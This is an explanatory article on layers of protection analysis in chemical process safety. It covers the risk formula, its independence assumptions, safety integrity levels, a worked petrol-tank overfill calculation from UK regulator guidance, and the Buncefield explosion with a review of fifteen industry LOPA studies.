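# Layers of protection analysis: estimating the risk that remains when safeguards are imperfect and slow

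## What layers of protection analysis is and how it calculates risk

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a hazard will cause harm despite several safeguards. Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and engineers in refineries and chemical plants now use it to decide whether a dangerous process has enough protection. The analyst takes one way an accident could begin, estimates how often that happens, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure. The company then compares the result with the highest frequency it will accept.

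No safeguard works every time. A relief valve that fails one time in a hundred still removes 99% of the risk, and a second safeguard removes most of the rest if it does not fail for the same reason as the valve. Developers of AI systems face a similar calculation when they put a filter in front of a language model and a monitor behind it.

### Scenarios and layers

An analyst works on one scenario at a time. A scenario links one initiating event (the failure or action that starts the accident) to one harm. For example, a reactor that could burst because its cooling fails or because someone adds the wrong chemical has two scenarios. Each has its own frequency and its own safeguards, since a device that protects against lost cooling may do nothing about a wrong chemical. To find how often the reactor bursts for any reason, the analyst adds the frequencies of the scenarios.

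The usual safeguards come in a rough order, from the inside of the process outwards. The innermost is process design. For example, a vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the reaction can reach needs no further protection against overpressure. Next is the basic process control system, the computers and valves that hold temperature and pressure at their set points. If the temperature drifts anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator has to work out what is wrong and act. The next safeguard is an automatic shutdown function, which cuts the feed or the heat without human action. After that, a relief valve opens mechanically when the pressure reaches its setting. If the contents still escape, a containment wall (called a dike or a bund) holds the liquid. The emergency services of the plant and the town are the last resort.

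*Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the first textbook on the method, gives much the same list. It comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) set up in 1985. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes IEC 61511, the main standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants. It also draws the safeguards as layers around the process, but IEC (2003) adds that the drawing implies no hierarchy.

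A demand occurs each time a safeguard has to act. The safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not do its job when that happens.

The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason put forward in 1990, illustrates this arithmetic. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In LOPA, a defence's PFD corresponds to the fraction of its slice taken up by holes. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of a clear path through all the slices if the positions of the holes in different slices are independent.

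### The formula

The residual frequency is how often per year the harm is still expected once every layer has had its chance:

residual frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

For a reactor that overheats, with two layers to protect it, the whole calculation takes three lines:

- A control loop fails and overheats the reactor: 0.1 per year.
- The operator fails to act on the alarm: 0.1. The relief valve fails to open: 0.01.
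- Residual frequency: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

These are round numbers for illustration, though the first has some basis. IEC does not let an analyst assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 per year.

Only the first factor is a frequency. The others are probabilities between zero and one. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) report in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that analysts often mistakenly multiply two frequencies together, which produces an answer in "per year squared". The 2001 textbook's principal authors included Bridges and Dowell, who spend much of the 2026 paper criticizing how people have used the book.

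The formula overestimates the accident rate when a layer has to act very often. Suppose demands reach the first layer ten times a year, its PFD is 0.01, and technicians test it once a year. The formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents per year. But a PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests means the layer breaks down only about 0.02 times a year (an undiscovered fault lasts half a year on average), and the harm cannot happen more often than the layer breaks down. Bridges and colleagues therefore advise starting from the layer's own failure rate, instead of the initiating event frequency, whenever demands come more than twice as often as tests. Using the usual formula in such cases errs on the safe side, but it leads to protection the plant does not need.

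### What the multiplication assumes

Probability theory supplies a longer version of the formula that holds for any set of layers which either stop a scenario or do nothing to it:

residual frequency = initiating event frequency × P(layer 1 fails, given the initiating event) × P(layer 2 fails, given the initiating event and the failure of layer 1) × …

LOPA replaces each layer's conditional probability of failure with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) measured or looked up for that layer alone. This substitution is accurate only if one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the next will fail, and the initiating event doesn't change the reliability of any layer.

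The calculation rests on two further assumptions about failure. Each layer either works fully or fails completely, so the calculation can't represent a relief valve that opens halfway. A layer must also act in time to count as working. If an operator takes twenty minutes to close the right valve, that is soon enough for a reactor that would burst in an hour, but too late for one that would burst in ten minutes.

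Bridges and colleagues show how much independence can matter with the example of a water pipe in Houston. Electric heating keeps the pipe from freezing, and its power fails once a year. Freezing weather lasts about one week a year, a probability of 0.02. Multiplying the two, which assumes they are independent, gives one freeze every fifty years. But freezing weather also causes power failures, and if the outage always coincides with the cold, the pipe freezes every year, fifty times as often as calculated. That is the worst case, since some outages will happen in summer. A LOPA would usually use a safeguard's PFD in place of the probability of freezing weather, but the error would be the same if freezing weather disabled the safeguard.

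Strictly, no two layers in one plant are independent, because the same people maintain them and the same managers set the budget. IEC requires only that the likelihood of failures shared between layers be "sufficiently low" compared with what the layers have to achieve. For example, the material that plugs relief valves could also plug the sensors of the shutdown system. In the reactor example, the operator and the relief valve should both fail on one demand in a thousand. If a sticky product blocked both the valve and the alarm's sensor on one demand in a thousand, that single cause would roughly double the residual frequency.

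### What counts as an independent protection layer

A LOPA credits only safeguards that are independent protection layers, or IPLs. An IPL can stop the scenario by itself, regardless of the initiating event or what the other layers do, and someone can check its performance. Many safeguards in a plant don't qualify. Training and warning signs may well prevent accidents, but nobody can show that a sign will stop a particular scenario by itself nine times out of ten.

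The 2001 textbook required IPLs to be effective, independent and auditable. In its current summary of the method, CCPS lists seven attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. The longer list mostly explains the shorter one in more detail. Functionality is whether the layer can do the particular job required of it, for instance whether a relief valve is large enough for the flow that a runaway reaction produces. The consultancy Primatech also counts speed and the ability to work after other layers have failed as part of functionality. Integrity is the amount of risk reduction that the layer's design and upkeep can reasonably deliver, and reliability is whether it keeps working as intended over time. Auditability requires records and tests that an outsider could inspect. Access security keeps anyone from bypassing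 the layer without permission, and management of change means that someone reviews a modification before the plant makes it.

Independence takes the most investigation to establish. Bridges and colleagues count two loops of the same control system as two layers only if each has its own sensor, input card, processor card, output card and valve. The loops may share only the backplane that the cards plug into. Similarly, one shift of operators counts only once per scenario, so a second operator on the same team who double-checks the first does not count as another layer. A control system whose failure starts the accident is also a poor candidate for stopping it. Even when an ordinary control system counts as a layer, IEC limits its risk reduction to a factor of less than ten and notes that part of the system may be the source of the event.

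The PFD must also cover everything the layer needs to work. For a shutdown function, this includes the sensor, the logic and the valve, as well as the chance that a technician leaves the function in bypass or miscalibrates all its sensors in the same way. Bridges and colleagues say that the standards for shutdown systems count only the instruments, and that adding human errors can lower a function from the third reliability grade to the first.

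### From a gap to a safety integrity level

Those grades are the safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL is a band of PFD that an automatic shutdown function has to achieve, and each step up is ten times more reliable. IEC sets the bands as follows for functions that act on demand:

| Level | PFD | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
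| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants. The IEC tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain over the life of a plant. It suggests changing the process or adding other layers instead.

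LOPA connects these bands to a company's idea of acceptable risk. The tolerable frequency is the highest residual frequency that an organisation or regulator accepts for a given severity of harm. Where it refers to deaths, the analyst may also multiply by conditional modifiers, which AIChE defines as probabilities such as ignition or the presence of people. If the residual frequency is too high, division gives the PFD that a new layer must have:

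required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ residual frequency with the existing layers

In the reactor example, the existing layers leave a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. If the company tolerates 10⁻⁵ per year, the new layer needs a PFD of 0.1 or lower, and a SIL 1 shutdown function is enough. If it tolerates only 10⁻⁶, the required PFD is 0.01, which requires SIL 2.

A designer may also reach a high SIL by combining lower ones. IEC allows a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together to meet a need for SIL 3, with their PFDs multiplied as in LOPA. Bridges and colleagues have seen analysts misuse this rule. A plant has one shutdown function with two sensors and two valves, where either sensor can trip it and either valve can stop the flow. The analyst records it as two functions, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiplies their PFDs. The calculated protection improves, but both "functions" still run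 through one logic unit, and whatever fouls one sensor is likely to foul the other.

The division can also lead people to ask the wrong question first. According to the same account, some companies ask which SIL they need before asking whether the risk is already tolerable or whether something simpler would lower it. They end up with too many shutdown systems and too many false trips, and restarting a plant after a false trip has its own dangers.

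### Between a hazard study and a fault tree

The scenarios for a LOPA come from a qualitative hazard study, usually a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant drawings, asks at each point what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure deviated from its intended value, and judges from experience whether the safeguards are sufficient. Fault-tree analysis is much more detailed. It starts from the accident and works backwards through every combination of faults that could cause it, down to single components. Event-tree analysis works forwards from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails.

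LOPA sits in between, and AIChE advertises it as the "much-needed middle ground" on its page for *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). A LOPA calculation follows a single path through an event tree, the one on which every safeguard fails. This makes it quick, but it also means LOPA cannot handle shared causes. An analyst can enter the same power supply under two safeguards in a fault tree and work out how its loss affects both, but cannot do this with a list of PFDs. Bridges and colleagues say that if the layers are not independent, LOPA cannot be used and the analyst needs an event tree or a fault tree.

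They also think companies use the method far too much. The originators expected teams to use it for the 1% to 5% of scenarios identified in a hazard study that puzzle them, but some of their clients now insist on it for every scenario.

According to CCPS, before layers of protection analysis companies sometimes settled how many safeguards were enough by emotional appeals or "the loudness or persistence of an individual". In the late 1980s the American chemical manufacturers' association asked its members for "sufficient layers of protection" without a way to tell what was sufficient. CCPS's guidelines on safe automation outlined one in 1993, for choosing the safety integrity level (SIL) of a shutdown function, and several companies developed the idea separately. Engineers at some of them wanted credit for the other safeguards their plants already had, because early drafts of shutdown standards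 would have required a minimum SIL for a given harm regardless of those safeguards.

The companies compared notes at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in October 1997 and agreed that the method needed a book, which appeared in 2001. Two companion volumes followed, one on conditional modifiers in 2013 and one on initiating events and IPLs in 2015. LOPA was first mentioned in IEC 61511 in late 1999, in a draft of the standard's third part. In the current edition, IEC (2016), the method has its own annex, which offers guidance on choosing a SIL but is only informative, so a plant may choose by other means. The method has also spread beyond the chemical industry. In *Applying Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) to Accelerator Safety Systems Design*, Tao and Murphy recommend it for particle accelerators.

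### How far to trust the number

Even a careful LOPA gives only an order of magnitude. Each input is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and Bridges and colleagues argue that the product can be no more certain than its least certain factor. They would write the reactor's result as 10⁻⁴±¹, between once in 1,000 years and once in 100,000. That range assumes that high and low guesses cancel out, but they expect the errors to fall in the same direction because the same management system is responsible for all the layers. Even so, the errata to the 2001 textbook give three significant figures when they correct the residual frequency in one worked example to 1.21 × 10⁻⁶.

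They use nuclear power as a cautionary example. Licensing studies for reactors, they say, had to show a meltdown frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, and study after study did. They count eight meltdowns in some 9,000 reactor-years of operation, or five excluding three that nobody has published. Five meltdowns give a rate of about 6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, several hundred times the prediction. The comparison is crude, since it pools reactors of very different designs and the three unpublished cases are hard to check. But even with twice as many years of operation, five meltdowns would give a rate more than 200 times the prediction.

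From this they conclude that a calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year is meaningless, because mistakes by the people who run and maintain all the layers will outweigh every other source of risk. If they are right, the reactor example is already at the limit of what LOPA can support, and adding the SIL 1 function, which lowers the calculated frequency to 10⁻⁵ per year, takes it past that limit. The extra function may still be worth having. They advise relying on LOPA to compare designs, but not for absolute frequencies.

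Better data would narrow this uncertainty, but would not help where the formula represents the safeguards incorrectly. The formula does this in three cases: when a layer reduces the harm without preventing it (partial effect), when a layer acts too late (delay), and when one layer's failure makes another's more likely (dependence).

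## Overfilling a petrol tank: a complete calculation

When a petrol tank overflows, the falling liquid breaks into droplets and evaporates, and on a still night the vapour can spread 250 metres before it ignites. After such a cloud exploded at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, regulators and fuel companies wrote guidance on applying LOPA to tank overflows. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, from July 2007, gives a complete calculation for an imaginary depot. A second group replaced it in 2009 with another Health and Safety Executive report of the same title, which has stricter rules about which safeguards count. The depot's tank passes in the 2007 version, but under a strict reading of the later rules it needs an automatic shut-off.

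The numbers are for illustration only, and the 2007 task group told real sites to produce their own.

### The harm and the target

A single pipeline fills the depot's three petrol tanks, A, B and C, through hand-operated valves. The analysis covers tank A. The harm is an explosion that kills between two and ten people, and the tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁶ per year, or once in a million years.

British regulators call a risk of death "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million per year for any one person. The 2007 guidance uses this figure but says that it fits badly. It applies to a person's total risk of death from everything on a site, whereas a LOPA covers one scenario. Regulators also normally derive limits for multiple deaths in a different way.

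The 2009 guidance lets a site exceed 10⁻⁶ per year, up to 10⁻⁴, for an explosion that could kill two to ten people, provided the site has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the explosion could kill 11 to 50 people, the broadly acceptable frequency falls to 10⁻⁷ per year. An analyst who misjudges how many people are in range can therefore get the required SIL wrong by one level before estimating how likely any failure is.

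### Three ways to overfill the tank

Each tank receives one delivery a week, which takes about 12 hours, and the depot's own operators have to stop it at the right level. The 2007 example has three initiating events:

| Initiating event | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| An operator miscalculates the free space in tank A | 52 deliveries × 0.01 chance of a mistake × 0.1 chance that hourly checks miss it | 0.052 |
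| An operator fills tank A instead of B or C | 104 deliveries × 0.001 chance of a mistake × 0.1 chance that a colleague's check misses it × 0.5 chance that A is already nearly full | 0.0052 |
| Tank A's gauge sticks or reads low | Taken from a separate study of how the gauge fails | 0.0006 |

The factor of 0.5 in the second row accounts for an enabling condition, which has to hold for the mistake to cause an overflow but is neither a failure nor a safeguard. If tank A is nearly empty, the operators have hours to notice that petrol is going to the wrong place.

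The most common enabling condition is time at risk. A gauge can fail on any day of the year, but a tank can overflow only while it is filling, which for tank A is about 7% of the year. An analyst may therefore multiply the gauge's failure rate by 0.07, but AIChE allows this only if someone would find a failed gauge before the next delivery. Otherwise a gauge that sticks on Monday can cause an overflow on Friday, and the analyst must include every failure in the year. The depot's operators meet this requirement by measuring the level by hand before each delivery. The analyst does not apply the 0.07 factor to human errors, because they are already counted per delivery.

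The 2007 guidance omits the gauge study, but its result is plausible. IEC's minimum for an ordinary control system is about 0.09 dangerous failures a year. Multiplying this by 0.07 for the fraction of time at risk, and by 0.1 for the chance that hourly checks miss the fault, also gives about 0.0006 a year.

The factor of 0.1 in the first row is harder to defend, because the operator who made the mistake also does the hourly checks. The 2009 guidance treats such self-checks as part of the operator's basic reliability, unless a specialist assessment supports separate credit. Without that factor, the frequency is 0.52 per year, ten times higher. A colleague's check of the valves is more convincing, but only if the colleague works out independently which valve should be open. If the first operator points to the valve, the colleague can confirm that it is open but not that it is the right one.

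### Which alarms earn credit

Two alarms could warn the operators that the level is too high. One uses the tank gauge and sounds at a fixed high level and at a lower level that the operator sets to mark the end of the delivery. Since both signals come from the same gauge, they count as one layer, with a PFD of 0.1 that includes the operator's response.

The second alarm has its own float switch. The alarm's equipment has a PFD of 0.007, and when the alarm sounds, the operators fail to respond one time in a hundred. The PFD of the whole layer is 0.007 + 0.993 × 0.01, or about 0.017. The operators have 40 minutes between this alarm and an overflow, and need at most 30 to stop the flow.

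Neither version of the guidance credits the gauge alarm when the gauge has failed. A gauge stuck at half full still reads half full when the tank overflows, so its alarm never sounds. Counting that alarm would make overflows from gauge failure look ten times rarer than they are.

The two versions differ when an operator causes the problem. The 2007 example credits the gauge alarm even if the person who must answer it has miscalculated the free space. The simplest approach in the 2009 guidance gives no credit for the same person responding correctly to a later alarm. The miscalculation also weakens the alarm itself, because the operator uses the wrong figure to set the end-of-delivery signal, which then comes too late. The fixed high-level signal still works, but the person hearing it believes the tank has room for the whole delivery. An analyst can claim credit for the operator recovering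 from the mistake only if a specialist in human error carries out a detailed assessment.

The float-switch alarm has a better claim to credit, because it sounds where anyone in the control room can respond. But the 2007 task group concedes that both alarms depend on operators, and that one major distraction could affect the whole site. Bridges and colleagues count a shift only once per scenario. If the initial mistake counts as that one time, neither alarm earns any credit against the two human errors. This reading is probably too strict for a control room with several people, since a colleague will sometimes catch the mistake. But a PFD of 0.017 assumes that the colleagues respond as reliably as if nobody on the shift had made a mistake.

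### From an overflow to a death

Most overflows would kill nobody. Because the target refers to deaths, the 2007 example multiplies by four conditional modifiers. The later guidance casts doubt on all of them:

| Conditional modifier | Value in 2007 | Objection in the 2009 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the overflow in time to stop it | 0.4 | Noticing helps only if operators can stop the flow without using another layer's valve |
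| The vapour ignites | 0.3 | A value of 0.3 that companies quote comes from offshore blowouts; for large, long releases the probability approaches 1 |
| At least two people are nearby | 0.05 | The factor is not independent if operators go to investigate |
| The explosion kills them | 0.8 | The probability is 1 within 250 metres, except in a building designed to withstand the blast |

Together they come to 0.0048, or about one fatal explosion in 200 overflows. They reduce the calculated risk more than either alarm does.

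### Adding up and comparing with the target

With the alarm credits of the 2007 example, the sum is:

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Gauge alarm | Float-switch alarm | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculated space | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wrong tank | 0.0052 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gauge failure | 0.0006 | no credit | 0.017 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | | 10.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

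Multiplying the total by 0.0048 gives a residual frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or once in two million years. The tank meets its target by a factor of about two.

The analyst has to add the three rows and compare the total with the target, because the tolerable frequency applies to the explosion however it begins. Adding them hardly matters in this example, since miscalculated space accounts for over 80% of the total, but it can matter a great deal when several causes are about equally likely. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through a petrol tank with five initiating events and a target of 10⁻⁷. The worst event alone requires a further layer with a PFD of 0.017 (SIL 1), while all five together require a PFD of 0.0046 (SIL 2). Chambers, who helped write the 2009 guidance and reviews LOPA studies for the regulator,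 has seen many that took a single cause from one line of a hazard study without looking for others.

His example also shows how easily a shared part can be overlooked. It credits both an automatic trip and a field operator who checks the level, each with a PFD of 0.1. But the operator stops the flow by setting off that same trip, so a jammed trip valve would defeat both layers.

### The shut-off the tank needs

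On the strict reading, neither alarm protects tank A against human error, which causes nearly all the demands. Suppose the depot connects the float switch to a valve that closes automatically, in place of the float-switch alarm. The gauge alarm earns no credit against any of the three initiating events, so the shut-off is the only layer left, and it faces all 0.0578 demands per year:

- Residual frequency without the shut-off: 0.0578 × 0.0048 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year.
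- Required PFD: 10⁻⁶ ÷ (2.8 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.0036, which is SIL 2.

The 2007 guidance also includes a version of the calculation with a SIL 2 shut-off, which has a PFD of 0.005. This version keeps the credit for the gauge alarm and gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year. One column of the table mistakenly lists 0.017 for the shut-off, but the total is correct only with 0.005 throughout. The guidance also raises the probability that nobody notices the overflow from 0.4 to 0.6 without explanation.

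If the gauge alarm gets no credit and the original 0.4 is used, that shut-off would leave a frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. This misses the target even though the shut-off is a SIL 2 function. The depot should therefore specify the PFD it needs as well as the SIL.

An automatic valve can also create new hazards. Closing it suddenly may cause a pressure surge in the pipeline or block the flow from a ship or refinery that cannot stop at once. Even so, the 2009 guidance makes a fully automatic shut-off of at least SIL 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks.

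### How analysts misuse conditional modifiers

The required 0.0036 still depends on the 2007 modifiers. Two of LOPA's originators distrust such factors altogether. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, point out that a plant cannot test the probability that a vapour cloud will ignite in the way it can test a relief valve every year. That probability is also not usually reviewed when the plant changes, for example when a contractor parks a generator near the tanks. When CCPS proposed a book on these factors, Bridges and Dowell advised against publishing it. Bridges then joined the committee, mainly to add warnings.

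Double counting is a common error. Some companies define their severity categories by the size of a release, and set the tolerable frequency for each category with the chances of ignition and death already in mind. An analyst who applies the modifiers to such a category counts the same reduction in risk twice. *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* therefore restricts them to studies that measure harm to people. In the worst cases, according to Bridges and colleagues, analysts add modifiers just to make the result meet the target.

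They recommend never counting the chance that vapour will not ignite as a risk reduction factor. For instance, a plant may issue a welding permit when no flammable material is present, and a later change in operating conditions may release vapour near the sparks.

Bridges and colleagues say that presence is the modifier people misuse most. If people spend 5% of their time near the tank, an analyst may enter 0.05, which assumes that they come and go regardless of what is happening there. But if the alarm procedure sends operators to investigate, they will be at the tank because of the overflow, and the probability of presence is 1. Bridges and colleagues also set it to 1 whenever human error starts the scenario. That value can be right for tank A even if the operator miscalculates the free space from the control room. The depot has staff in that room at all times, and they are in danger if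 the building is within 250 metres of the tank and cannot withstand the blast.

Raising the probability that someone is present from 0.05 to 1 lowers the required PFD from 0.0036 to 0.00018, which is SIL 3. If ignition is also certain, the shut-off needs a PFD of about 0.00005, which is SIL 4. A team facing that result has an obvious reason to look for a smaller ignition probability.

Some publications defend modifiers. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns that assuming every release ignites, when far fewer do, can misdirect safety spending. *Don't be Afraid of Conditional Modifiers* (2016) acknowledges that people misuse them but calls them reasonable practice when analysts apply them properly.

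Some modifiers are also much easier to check than others. The 2009 guidance adds one for calm, stable weather, since wind would disperse the cloud. Chambers uses 0.03 for it in his example, based on weather records. With that value for tank A and every other modifier set to 1, the required PFD is about 0.0006, which falls in SIL 3. But weather is not fully independent of whether people are present, because still air is more common at night, when fewer people are at work but nearby houses are full.

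Bridges and colleagues would drop the modifiers and accept a higher calculated frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year for a scenario that could kill several people. For tank A, this gives a required PFD of 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.0578 = 0.0017. Both methods give SIL 2 here because the modifiers reduce the calculated risk by a factor of about 200, while the looser target allows a frequency 100 times higher. Nobody can adjust the fixed target to suit one tank, but it requires the same shut-off for a remote tank as for one beside a housing estate if an explosion at either could kill several people.

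### Changing two inputs by a factor of three

The 2009 guidance requires a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion survives. Two obvious candidates for tank A are the chance that the hourly checks miss a miscalculation (0.1) and the chance of ignition (0.3). A factor of three is a modest change, given that Bridges and colleagues put the usual uncertainty of a LOPA input at a factor of ten either way. Keeping the strict alarm credits and the other 2007 values, the shut-off needs the following:

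| Chance that checks miss the mistake | Chance of ignition | Required PFD | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.027 | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0036 | SIL 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0013 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0012 | SIL 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | SIL 3 |

Tripling both inputs raises the requirement to SIL 3, and dividing both by three lowers it to SIL 1. Tripling either input alone leaves it at SIL 2, so an analyst who varied them one at a time would wrongly think the result robust. All of these input values are defensible, so a team could obtain any of the three levels without an arithmetic error. By contrast, tripling the frequency of gauge failure changes the required PFD by only 2%, so a better gauge study would be wasted effort.

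The depot could measure some of the inputs to this calculation. Its three tanks take 156 deliveries a year, so within a few years its records should show whether operators miscalculate 1% of them or 3%. But at 1%, the hourly checks would have only one or two mistakes a year to catch, so telling a miss rate of 0.1 from one of 0.3 would take about a decade. No single depot will ever collect data on how often large petrol clouds ignite. The 2007 guidance suggests a more rigorous method, such as a fault tree, where the modifiers decide the result, but that method would need the same ignition probability.

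## The Buncefield explosion and the review of fifteen LOPA studies

The tank that overflowed at Buncefield on 11 December 2005 had more protection than the imaginary tank A. It had a level gauge with alarms, operators to watch it, and a separate switch that should have closed the valves automatically, but all of them failed that night. When fuel companies later used LOPA to assess their tanks, government reviewers found that many of the studies treated safeguards as independent even though they shared equipment or operators.

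### Tank 912

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency investigated the accident together. Their findings on its causes are in the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards, the regulations for such sites). They give these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, 10 December | Petrol from a pipeline starts to fill Tank 912, which holds 6 million litres |
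| 03:05, 11 December | The displayed level stops rising, although the tank is still filling |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the tank roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm button, and the vapour explodes almost at once |

Ignition therefore came 24 minutes after the overflow began. Investigators had earlier estimated more than 40 minutes, according to Cedrec, a British legal information service. By 06:01 more than 250,000 litres had escaped, and in the still air the vapour had formed a cloud about 360 metres across. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, probably because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days, and Bridges and colleagues estimate the total cost at around £1 billion.

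The level gauge stuck at 03:05. Its three alarms used the same reading, so none of them could sound. The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank came back into service after maintenance. That is about 50 times a year, whereas LOPA studies commonly assume 0.1 dangerous failures a year for such a gauge. Some of the 14 faults may have been harmless, since a stuck gauge matters only while the tank is filling, but 0.1 a year would still have been far too low. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge themselves and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody established why it kept sticking.

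The operators were present but did not notice that, for two and a half hours, the display showed a constant level in a tank that was filling. The control room had one screen for the gauging system, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of four others. Supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. That night they were also confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. They had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline, so they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Even if they had noticed the problem, the emergency stop button on their screen would not have worked, because nobody had ever connected it. They would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

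The independent high-level switch was disabled. It had a test lever that, when raised, set off the alarm as if the tank were full. Technicians then had to return the lever to horizontal. A third position, below horizontal, was meant for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, supplied a padlock to hold the lever horizontal but did not make its purpose clear to Motherwell, which installed the switch. Motherwell's staff left the padlock off, seemingly because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever could be left down or fall down after a test, so regular testing, which normally lowers a layer's PFD, could disable this switch.

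The site had also operated tanks without working high-level switches before. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until July. A layer that is out of service for a quarter of a year has a PFD of at least 0.25 for that year, which is too high even for SIL 1. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had no high-level switch for at least nine months.

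Even a perfect bund would not have prevented the explosion, because a bund holds liquid but not vapour. The bunds at Buncefield also failed to hold the liquid, because fire destroyed the sealant in their joints. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked out and reached the groundwater. Staff had seen leaks in one of the bunds before the accident, but nobody had repaired them.

The emergency response came too late and may have made things worse. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw the vapour cloud and warned the staff, but the fire alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. Something else might have ignited it a few minutes later. Even so, LOPA cannot represent a safeguard that triggers the harm, because its formula treats a failed layer as having no effect.

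### The wrong accident

A LOPA of Tank 912 before the accident would probably have understated the risk even with accurate failure rates. Bridges and colleagues think most analysts would have expected the petrol to run down the side of the tank, collect in the bund and burn there as a pool fire. That would have been serious but not catastrophic, so the protection the industry now considers necessary would have looked excessive. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, adds that people believed a bund fire was the worst case and did not class it as a "major accident" under the regulations, though he thinks they should have.

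An error of this kind affects the whole calculation, and better data on gauges and switches would not correct it. Suppose a company tolerates a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year for a fire that might kill one person, and 10⁻⁷ per year for an explosion that might kill dozens. If it mistakes the explosion for the fire, it will accept a shut-off with a PFD 100 times too high. It will also credit the wrong safeguards, such as a sound bund, which can keep a pool fire from spreading but cannot contain a vapour cloud. And it will count only the people close to the tank, although the cloud can reach a car park on the neighbouring estate, as it did at Buncefield.

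It is less clear whether a careful analyst could have foreseen such a severe explosion. HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)* says that no major hazard assessment of the depot would have done so. The official investigators at first accepted the common view among British experts that the explosion was unprecedented. But they soon learned, as the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* acknowledges, that large clouds of petrol vapour had caused incidents in the open elsewhere, which British experts had overlooked. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Buncefield incident summary* now warns that explosions of this kind may be the dominant risk at fuel terminals.

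Analysts also overestimate risk. Bridges and colleagues see teams assume that a vessel will burst as soon as its pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting, although manufacturers test such vessels at 130% or 150% of that pressure. Bridges and colleagues would expect large leaks only above 200% and a catastrophic rupture only at 300% or 400%. In their experience, the industry overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it, and buys safety systems it does not need. Buncefield is their main example of underestimated risk.

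### Fifteen studies of tank overflows

After the accident, operators of British fuel depots sent HSE their own LOPA studies of tank overflows. HSE passed 15 of them to the Health and Safety Laboratory, where Chambers, Wilday and Turner examined seven in detail and tabulated the figures from all 15 in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009). The reviewers did not name the companies. They concede that some of their criticisms may be wrong because they knew nothing about the sites beyond what was in the studies.

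Data quality was the most widespread problem. All 15 studies took values from tables in the IEC standard without enough justification, although the tables only suggest ranges. The reviewers were particularly critical of copied human error probabilities, because these depend heavily on the site. Company B copied some of them from the made-up depot in the 2007 guidance, and it used reliability figures for a different model of controller from the one on its site. It also claimed credit for two vapour and liquid detectors per tank that it had not yet installed. These would have cut the chance of missing an overflow from 0.75 to 0.019.

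Several studies also divided an initiating event into steps and multiplied the steps' probabilities as if they were independent. Company A, which received ethanol and kerosene by ship, did this for the possibility that a ship carries too much ethanol:

14 deliveries a year × 0.001 (the ship's cargo exceeds its documents) × 0.001 (an outside inspector misses this) × 0.1 (the tank operator misses it) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year

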